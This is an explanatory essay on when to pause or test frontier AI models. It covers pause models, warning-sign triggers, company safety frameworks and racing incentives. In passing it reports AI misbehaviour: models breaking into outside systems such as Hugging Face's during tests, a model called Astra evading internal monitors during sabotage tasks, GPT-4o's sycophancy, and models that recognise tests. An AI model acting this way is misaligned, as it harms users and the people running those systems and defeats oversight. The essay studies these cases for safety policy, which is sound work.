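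In the scenario described above, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, with faster progress in the later years, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The tests increase expected utility in both scenarios, by about 3.6% in the first and 3% in the second. Across eight scenarios, the gain ranges from 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that tests may also help by guiding later safety work.

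### The objection to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this valuation leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish their importance. He also objects that it measures people's welfare by the length and quality of their lives and ignores most of what they want. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks that developers should not build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

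Leaving out future generations affects the calculation most. If extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent all future lives, the deaths that occur during a pause count for much less, and the hazard in the formula should be closer to the example's 0.1% than to 2.5%. The formula gives a pause of 29 years at 0.1% and eight months at 2.5%. Bostrom accepts that the valuation matters this much. He argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered the risk of extinction.

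On the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, one reader commented that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another objected to judging the matter only by the length and quality of existing people's lives. Bostrom replied to the second reader that he does not defend this valuation as the correct one in the paper, but that it may be part of a more plausible moral view. The delays in the table are therefore best read as what one set of interests would favour, and they do not settle how long a government should make developers wait.

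### Gan's model of a research pause

Binder and Bostrom take the rate of safety progress as given, whereas Gan makes it depend on how much computing power a laboratory spends on safety. The laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. In Gan's scenario these normally get 45%, 50% and 5%, and the total doubles every six months. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

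hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Catastrophe in this model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards over the whole period. Adding about 0.69 to the stock halves the hazard. More computing power brings diminishing returns, so moving all of it into safety research multiplies safety research's share by 20 but the rate of learning by only about 2.7.

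The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that the scenario would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It also judged that a system of outside risk assessors and government limits could lower that chance to about 40%. Gan represents this system as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5% share.

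Gan then works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.386. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, 12 months lower this to 0.493. State hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a probability of 40%. The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore an assumption of the model and provides no independent evidence that pauses work.

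Gan's own proposal would learn first and then resume development. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratory uses the other seven eighths for safety. Customers get nothing until the period ends at month 30.

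This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. It gives up all of the value of the laboratory's services in the first two years, and 13% of their value over five years. The 8% assumes that safety research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted figure, and at the fitted productivity the risk would be 2%. The 75% risk at full speed assumes the fitted productivity, and would be higher if research were less productive. Comparing 8% with 75% therefore understates the policy's benefit.

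Several other inputs are judgments too, including the even split between state and step hazard and the returns to extra computing power. The loss of services is sensitive to how long development takes. If reaching the final level took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the same kind of policy would give up 43% of five-year services. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, such as medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

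### Early or late?

In Gan's scenario, the best time for a 12-month research pause is at the start, because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. A short pause at the usual level of safety research stops being worthwhile after about month 16, when the current model is already very dangerous and little of the hazard remains to be reduced. This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late.

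Part of the disagreement is about how much more useful safety research becomes as models advance. Gan finds that if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models advance, the best time to start the pause is month 9. Starting then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause, so pausing early is only slightly less effective even in this case.

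The other part is about what the new system does while researchers study it. In Bostrom's main model, it harms nobody until its launch, but in Gan's, the most capable system stays in operation and its state hazard continues. Bostrom's assumption fits a laboratory that can keep the new system securely confined and use an older one for other work. Some Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, which is a reason to doubt that a model is harmless before its release.

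Gan and Bostrom also disagree about the computing power that builds up during a pause. Gan finds that an early 12-month pause would lower the risk by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the extra computing power would later take the laboratory through the dangerous levels faster. Bostrom lists this build-up as one way a pause could backfire. Gan's result assumes that each unit of progress is no more dangerous when it comes faster. The result could reverse if people need time between models to notice and correct problems.

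### The value of knowing whether safety research works

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, but the running example shows why such a measurement could be valuable. Suppose a pause lowers the payoff by 20, and research during it is equally likely to halve the 5% probability of danger or to achieve nothing. (These figures are all invented.) Pausing is worth 52.5 if the research works and 25 if it doesn't, an average of 38.75, so the company should deploy now for 45. If it could first find out whether the research would work, it would pause only in that case and expect 48.75. Evidence about whether the research would work is therefore worth up to 3.75.

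Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed about 4.9% a month and that no advance will come more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit stands in for the lead over a foreign rival. The regulator has to keep both promises at every level of productivity that the evidence has not ruled out. The table gives the lowest such level as a multiple of the fitted value.

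| Lowest productivity not ruled out | What the regulator can do | Cost in five-year services |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No policy keeps both promises | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 13% |
| 1 | 7.5 months of learning, then about 40% of computing power to safety | 4.1% |

Evidence that raised the lower limit from 0.69 to 1 would therefore let the regulator choose a policy that costs less than a third as much.

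If productivity is at the fitted level, the cheaper policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe and the more expensive one leaves 2%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than about one and a half times as bad as losing five years of the laboratory's services should still prefer the more expensive policy. The evidence would not change that person's choice between the two policies, so it would have no value for that decision. It would save money only for a regulator who is satisfied once the hazard is below the limit. Evidence that productivity was below 0.57 could be more important, because the regulator would then have to give up one of the promises or find another way to make the models safer.

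To get this evidence, researchers would have to measure how much their methods reduce the hazard and how well those methods work on stronger models. They could start with models that have planted faults, repair them, and check whether the same repair works on the next generation. Repairing planted faults is not the same as preventing a loss of control, so researchers would need to interpret the results cautiously.

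Gan's regulator chooses a rule at the start and does not revise it. A real regulator could measure progress during the first few months of learning and then extend or shorten the pause, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator adjusts a speed limit. Gan's figures do not include the value of that option.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

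Unlike the modelled pauses, the proposal applies to one use of a new AI model and would recur with each much stronger one. In an earlier essay, which Gan summarises, Amodei argued that slower progress could give safety research an extra year or two. Five waits of 75 days would add up to about a year.

A pause of 60 to 90 days would reduce risk only modestly unless laboratories also moved resources into safety. In Gan's scenario, a single 90-day pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 66% with the usual amount of safety research, or to about 55% if the laboratory also moved its capability researchers' computing power to safety. These figures assume that the laboratory then follows its original path. In the Bostrom scenario with the late pause, the first 60 to 90 days with a new system would lower its risk by about 18–26%. For a starting risk of 5%, the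 best pause in that scenario is 3.6 months, slightly longer than Amodei suggests.

A pause of two or three months would be far longer than the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, and would leave time to bring in outside testers, follow up suspicious results and repeat tests after a repair. How much it would reveal depends on how quickly problems appear. If a problem appeared at random about once a month under test conditions, researchers would have an 86% chance of seeing it within 60 days and a 95% chance within 90. If it appeared about once a year, the chances would be 15% and 22%.

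Researchers can sometimes make up for a short wait by testing more intensively. If a problem occurs about once a year on average, and its frequency depends on how much the model is used, ten times as many trials would raise the chance of seeing it within 60 days to about 81%. More trials would not help with a model that recognises tests, or with harm that builds up over years of use.

The running example shows roughly how likely useful results must be to justify a pause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that deploying means putting the model to work on AI research, that a 90-day wait loses a sixth of the benefits, and that the harm from a dangerous model stays the same. At the 5% prior, waiting is worth about 61 if the test is finished in time and 29 if it isn't, while deploying immediately is worth 45. The wait is worthwhile only if the test has at least a 49% chance of being finished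 in time. This also assumes that the laboratory would hold the model back if the test flagged it. Otherwise, the wait would help only by giving the laboratory time to make the model safer.

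## Whether warning signs change decisions

Most of the calculations so far assume that a company acts on what it learns, but real companies may not. By the time a company gets a worrying result, it may have announced a launch date, and its staff can usually think of an innocent explanation. The *response probability* is the probability that the decision-maker changes course when the evidence justifies it.

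A *warning sign* is evidence that makes serious harm seem more likely and could justify a different decision. It may come from a planned test, an accident, a user's complaint or an odd entry in a log.

### Setting a trigger in advance

A company can make a response more likely by deciding what it will do before a warning appears. A complete trigger specifies:

- the observation, in enough detail that two people reading the same records would agree on whether it had happened
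- how likely the observation is if the model is dangerous, and how likely if it is safe
- the action to take
- the person who must take it
- the deadline

The probabilities that a safe model and a dangerous model would show a given warning sign are easier to estimate honestly before the sign appears. Once it has appeared, anyone who wants to continue has a reason to argue that safe models show it all the time.

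OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a real trigger with most of these parts. If the company's monitoring system finds that a model in training or testing has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. But because three teams share the duty, each may wait for the others. OpenAI also gives no figures for how often harmless activity sets off the alarm. The first alert may take up to 30 minutes, so a model could act for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

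Some warning signs can trigger a response without anyone deciding to act. OpenAI set out further safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. The probability of a response to that detection should therefore be close to 100%.

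A general promise to stop is much weaker than one tied to a specific observation. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Because this promise doesn't specify an observation, nobody can say in advance what evidence would be enough to make Anthropic stop.

### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose the company in the running example deploys its model without a test but watches for a warning sign, which appears for 40% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones. (These figures are also invented.) At the 5% prior, the sign appears in 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 5.8% of deployments. Seeing the sign raises the probability of danger to 0.02 / 0.058, or about 34%. This is well above the 9.1% threshold, so the company should withdraw the model. If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls only to about 3%.

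If the company always withdraws the model after a warning sign, before any benefits or harms accrue, it saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 on dangerous models and loses 0.95 × 0.04 × 100 = 3.8 on safe ones. Monitoring is therefore worth 16.2. If the company responds only some of the time, and is equally likely to respond to true and false alarms, monitoring is worth 16.2 times the response probability.

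| Response probability | Value of monitoring | Chance that a dangerous model stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.2 | 3% |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 4.8% |
| 0% | 0 | 5% |

Even a company that always responds to warning signs has a 3% chance of leaving a dangerous model in use, because 60% of dangerous models show none. Its average loss from those models is 30, and only better detection or safer models could reduce it.

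The response probability can be low even if every step is fairly reliable. Someone has to notice the sign, report it and convince a person with authority, who then has to act in time. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success, the response probability is about 41% and monitoring is worth 6.6.

A funder can use the same calculation to choose between better monitoring and better decision-making. If the response probability is 50%, doubling the detection rate to 80% would add 10 and making a response certain would add 8.1. If the response probability is 10%, doubling the detection rate would add 2, but raising the response probability to 50% would add 6.5.

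A dangerous model may do some damage before the company withdraws it. If a safe model withdrawn by mistake loses all its value, responding to the warning sign is worthwhile only if withdrawal still prevents at least 19% of the damage a dangerous model would otherwise do.

The company also has to choose how sensitive to make the trigger. A more sensitive version that caught 70% of dangerous models and flagged 20% of safe ones would be worth 35 − 19 = 16, almost the same as the original. But it would go off in 22.5% of deployments instead of 5.8%, and most of those alarms would be false. It would be worth less if staff began to ignore it.

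### What companies have done

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released the update on April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas and encouraging impulsive behaviour. On April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a review published in early May, it said releasing the update had been the wrong call.

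OpenAI overruled the testers' private warning but acted within days of users' public complaints, when it could also easily restore the old version. If the testers' doubts had been a trigger for action, OpenAI would probably have delayed the update and looked for the cause. If users had not complained, the update would probably have stayed in place for longer, because the measures OpenAI was tracking were favourable.

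The next month, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That doubt was enough for Anthropic to add stricter protections, known as ASL-3, when it released the model on May 22, 2025. These include software that blocks dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model's weights. Without its policy, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 with the same safeguards as earlier models, since it had no proof of danger.

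Anthropic also had some control over what its policy required. Eight days before the release, it revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against some kinds of insider.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners after evaluators saw how well it could exploit security flaws. Without that evidence, Anthropic would probably have sold the model to the public, as it had done with earlier models.

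OpenAI's handling of Astra later that year tested a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

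A different OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Then, on the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements but let other work continue.

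OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. By then OpenAI had restarted a large training run it had paused, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In tests with requests designed to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning, and initially limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

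The halt was partial and short. OpenAI can argue that the work it allowed met the new requirements, and its rule permits development once adequate safeguards exist. But the framework did not define the Critical standard, so an outsider could not have used it to determine when the halt should end. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18.

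Some risk remained at release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better behaved than Sol but harder to monitor, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when researchers told it to.

Without the Critical rating, OpenAI would probably have released Astra earlier and with weaker protection. OpenAI said in August that it was slowing the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It is less clear how much of the delay the rating caused, because the Hugging Face breach had already led OpenAI to pause training and tighten security.

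In the most recent case, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month and would presumably have kept releasing models otherwise. It is too early to judge how long the pause will last or what evidence will lead the company to end it.

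In three of the four cases where a specific warning came before release, the company changed its plans. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the response probability runs from 19% to 99%, which would make the monitoring in the running example worth from 3.1 to 16.1. The real uncertainty is greater because companies choose which warnings to report, and a warning that a company ignored without visible harm may never become public.

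The responses were also milder than the one in the calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards, limited access or delayed a release, but no company permanently abandoned a model because of these warnings. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what a company would do with a valuable model it could not make safe.

### Whether company frameworks compel action

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for responding to dangerous capabilities. The frameworks differ in what they require the company to do after a worrying result.

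| Company | Result | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model reaches a Critical capability | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A model could replace all its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Report on the risks, and delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
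| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | A model reaches an "alert threshold" below a critical level | Assess the model and apply a response plan | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's rule comes closest to requiring a halt, but the safety group only makes recommendations. The company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version still listed as current on December 2, requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use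 poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed.

Some firm obligations remain. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It must delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It can stop delaying once it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic may also pause when the policy doesn't require it.

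At Google DeepMind, an alert leads first to a review. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that most response plans will centre on safeguards, but a plan may instead move the alert threshold if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to the public. This requirement concerns safeguards on the model's use and does not apply to internal use or further development. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

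### Binding triggers or discretion

In the running example, a company that always obeys its trigger gains 16.2. Managers with discretion could do better if they could tell which alarms were false. They would gain 20 if they withdrew every dangerous model that showed the sign and no safe ones. But if they acted on fewer than 81% of the true alarms, they would gain less than 16.2, even if they never acted on a false one.

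The case for rules is stronger when risks are catastrophic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. It recommends that developers define dangerous capability levels, link these to test scores, and forecast when models will reach each level so that safeguards are ready in time.

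Binding rules also let people outside the company know what to expect. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one.

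Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the move away from "hard commitments" in a post also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself to pause. If a company can rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient, the rule raises the response probability only to the extent that rewriting it would embarrass the company. A law or an outside body that could enforce the rule might raise that probability further.

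The strongest practical argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows how to write good triggers. Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

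A binding trigger can also require the wrong decision when circumstances change. In the running example, if other evidence had lowered the probability of danger to below about 1% before the sign appeared, the company should keep the model in use. At the 5% prior, if the sign turned out to appear for more than about 21% of safe models, following the trigger would lose more than it saved.

Some warning signs will be ones that nobody listed in advance. Cyberattacks were the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy specifically concerns them. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed a break-in rather than a capability rating.

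A company can combine automatic rules with judgment by stopping work automatically and letting people decide when to restart it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works roughly this way. Such a rule is most attractive when a short pause does little harm and continuing could do irreversible damage. It is less useful if the same managers can restart the work an hour later without giving reasons, so the rule should specify who may approve a restart and what evidence they need.

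### When nothing bad happens

A company that ignores a warning will often see no harm follow. In the running example, about two-thirds of the models that show the warning sign are safe, and a dangerous model may do no visible harm for a long time. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing its disaster in any month. If the company keeps using a model after the sign appears, one month without a disaster lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 34% to 32%. After ten such months the probability is still about 15.5%, and it takes 16 to fall below the 9.1% threshold. Managers who remember ten good months may be far more confident in the model than a 15.5% probability of danger justifies.

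Accidents that end without serious harm are especially easy to misread. They are evidence both that a safeguard failed and that the damage was limited. Unless something dependable limited the damage, the failure should usually raise the estimated danger. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That is reassuring about the products, but the breach happened during research, where OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every model using tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

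Google DeepMind includes the past frequency and severity of related events among the factors for judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Such a record is useful for common harms, but a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that a rare one won't happen. Better tests may show that a model is further from danger than the company thought, which would be a much stronger reason to move an alert threshold than the absence of a catastrophe with the last model.

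Acting on a warning can also produce false reassurance. When a company withdraws a model, it may never learn whether the model was dangerous. If staff assume that each uneventful withdrawal was a false alarm, they will become less willing to respond to the next warning. In the running example, most withdrawn models are safe, yet each withdrawal gains the company an average of 279. The company can correct the staff's assumption by continuing to study withdrawn models under secure conditions, which would also improve its estimates of how often the warning sign appears in dangerous and safe models.

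## When rival developers change the value of information

A company that holds back a model because of a warning may lose its customers to a rival that had no warning or ignored one. Rivals also react to what the company knows, which can make even free and accurate information harmful. The calculations so far mostly leave out these effects.

### Why more information can hurt

Free information can't hurt a single decision-maker who reasons perfectly, because they can ignore it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, explain why this argument fails when there are several players. In their example, two firms each decide how much to produce. If they decide at the same time, they earn equal profits. If the second firm sees the first's decision before making its own, the first will produce more, knowing that the second will then earn the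 most by producing less. If the price is 1 minus total output and production is free, the second firm's profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16. The second firm would be better off if it could commit to not looking, but once it has looked, cutting its output is its best response.

More information can hurt a player in some games, but *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that it can't when one side's gain is always the other's loss. AI developers are not in such a game, because a catastrophe would harm all of them.

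Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that news can leave a whole community worse off. In this model, people own claims to corn, each paying out in only one of two possible futures. Someone who alone learns which future is coming can sell the worthless claims and buy more of the others, but only at other people's expense, because the news doesn't produce any more corn. People who own different claims can trade to protect themselves against the worse outcome. If the news comes out before they trade, they lose that protection, just as nobody can insure a house that is already on fire. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

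The conclusion can change if people can use the news to produce more. Hirshleifer adds an investment that can yield 25 units of corn in one future or 24 in the other, but not both. Public news then has a social benefit, because everyone can choose the right investment, and that benefit may outweigh the loss of protection. Safety research usually has this kind of benefit, since a developer can use it to avoid deploying a dangerous model. It does net harm only if the harm from rivals' reactions exceeds the benefit of the better decision.

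### A market study that hurts both developers

Suppose two developers have built models to the same design, so either both models are safe or both are dangerous. Each developer starts from the 5% prior and can deploy now or wait for the running example's test. If there is a disaster, each loses 1,000, whoever causes it. If the models are safe, the market is worth 200. The developers think there is a 25% chance that all the customers will go to whichever deploys first, with an even chance for each developer if both deploy together. Otherwise, the customers will divide evenly between them. All these figures are invented. The table shows the expected payoff to one developer.

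| This developer | Its rival | Shared market | Winner takes all | Market unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Deploys | Waits | 45 | 140 | 68.75 |
| Waits | Deploys | 45 | −50 | 21.25 |
| Deploys | Deploys | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If the developers don't know which market they are in, they can both wait, because neither would gain by deploying while the other waits. Suppose both then read a free and perfectly accurate market study. If it shows a shared market, they still wait. If it shows that the winner takes all, each does better by deploying, whether or not the other does, so both deploy untested models and get 45 each. Their average payoff is 0.75 × 75.5 + 0.25 × 45 = 67.9, so the study lowers each developer's payoff by 7.6. Neither can avoid the loss by ignoring the study, because the other would then take the whole market.

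The same study could also help if the developers distrusted each other and would both have deployed without it. Deploying would get them only 45, but with the study they could safely wait in a shared market, and would gain 22.9 on average. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that a game often has several stable outcomes, so the value of information depends on which one the players would otherwise have reached.

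### Tan's race to deploy

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a catastrophe may not slow a race. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could greatly outperform people in every economically important field. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each country. The country that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs for coming first and second are:

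First = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares them. Coming first is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is.

In the running example at the 10% prior, suppose that coming second is worth nothing and that deployment has no other downside.

| | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 |
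|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −10 | −910 |
| Rival deploys first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

A developer without a rival would withhold the model. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy is better off by 90 if it deploys first, whether the loss from a disaster is 1,000 or 10,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger loss from disaster widens this region, because it raises the value at which deployment would break even but doesn't change the value at which countries start to race.

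Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but each would still prefer to come first. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### What Tan's prediction depends on

Tan compares coming first with coming second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. This is reasonable only if the rival will deploy regardless of what the developer does. In the running example at the 10% prior, suppose that a developer that holds back would never deploy the model. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the developer should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to deploy. If the loss is 10,000, it should deploy only if that chance is above 91%. So the size of the disaster matters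 a great deal unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of coming first. The size of the risk also matters more in other models than in Tan's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. It treats uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful to both sides and lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms keep racing if the shared risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

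The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys first. Suppose a developer thinks its own model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and its rival's has a 15% chance. Deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth an extra 50 if the loss from a disaster is 1,000 and 500 if it is 10,000. Tan calls this extra reason to deploy the "saviour premium". A warning shot could then speed up the race, because the developers most worried about a catastrophe would have the most reason to deploy before a rival they considered careless.

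The effect reverses if the rival is safer. If the rival's model had only a 2% chance of being dangerous, the advantage of coming first would fall from 90 to 10 at a disaster cost of 1,000. At a cost of 10,000, coming first would be worse by 710. Evidence that a rival is careful can therefore make waiting worthwhile, and so can sharing a method that makes the rival's model safer.

A larger payoff for second place weakens the incentive to race too. Suppose deployment costs 20 and second place gets 40% of the value. At the 10% prior, a developer can expect a safe model to bring in 54 before costs if it comes first and 36 if it comes second. The difference of 18 is less than the deployment cost, so the developer would rather let its rival go first. If both developers prefer this, neither has to deploy for fear of coming second, and each can weigh the benefits of deployment against the full loss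 from a disaster.

Tan's prediction about warnings applies to news about how bad a catastrophe would be. News about how likely a catastrophe is can still matter, because a dangerous AGI is also less likely to deliver the prize. If second place is worth nothing and deployment costs 20, coming first is better than coming second only if the model has more than a 20% chance of being safe, so strong enough evidence of danger would stop even Tan's racers.

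### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to make waiting worthwhile again. One is a treaty that guarantees the developer in second place a share of the benefits. In the example with a deployment cost of 20, that share would have to be about 45% to prevent deployments that are bad for the two developers together. The other is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. It would have to be twice the catastrophe cost, or 2,000 in the example, because the disaster harms both developers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Suicide Region* (2025), has a different formula that wrongly implies no liability is necessary if second place is worth nothing.

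Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to post the money in advance. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan thinks it would be impossible to post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But a penalty for every uncertified deployment can be much smaller than a penalty for only the unsafe ones. At the 10% prior, a certain loss of 200 deters as much as a 10% chance of losing 2,000. The scheme would need tests that outsiders trusted, so it could make research on safety evaluation more valuable.

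### Warnings that reach a rival

A developer may also worry that publishing a warning will help its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can prove it. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But a rival may also take it as a sign that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research, even if it fully believes the warning. Laboratories with valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

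Ding nevertheless finds that voluntary warnings reduce risk if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident. The laboratory pays to prepare the report, suffers if its rival catches up and would be harmed by an accident. It will therefore publish only if it expects the defenders' work to lower the risk by more than the rival's acceleration raises it. Tan's model has no defenders, which helps explain why warnings have so little effect in it.

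This guarantee can fail if someone pays laboratories to report. Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling the total reward for reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Checking only whether the warnings were accurate would miss this. A confidential channel to defenders can make rivals less likely to speed up after a public warning.

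There is little evidence on how strongly developers react to one another's warnings. Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release plans. Developers do seem to respond to news of progress. For example, OpenAI said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

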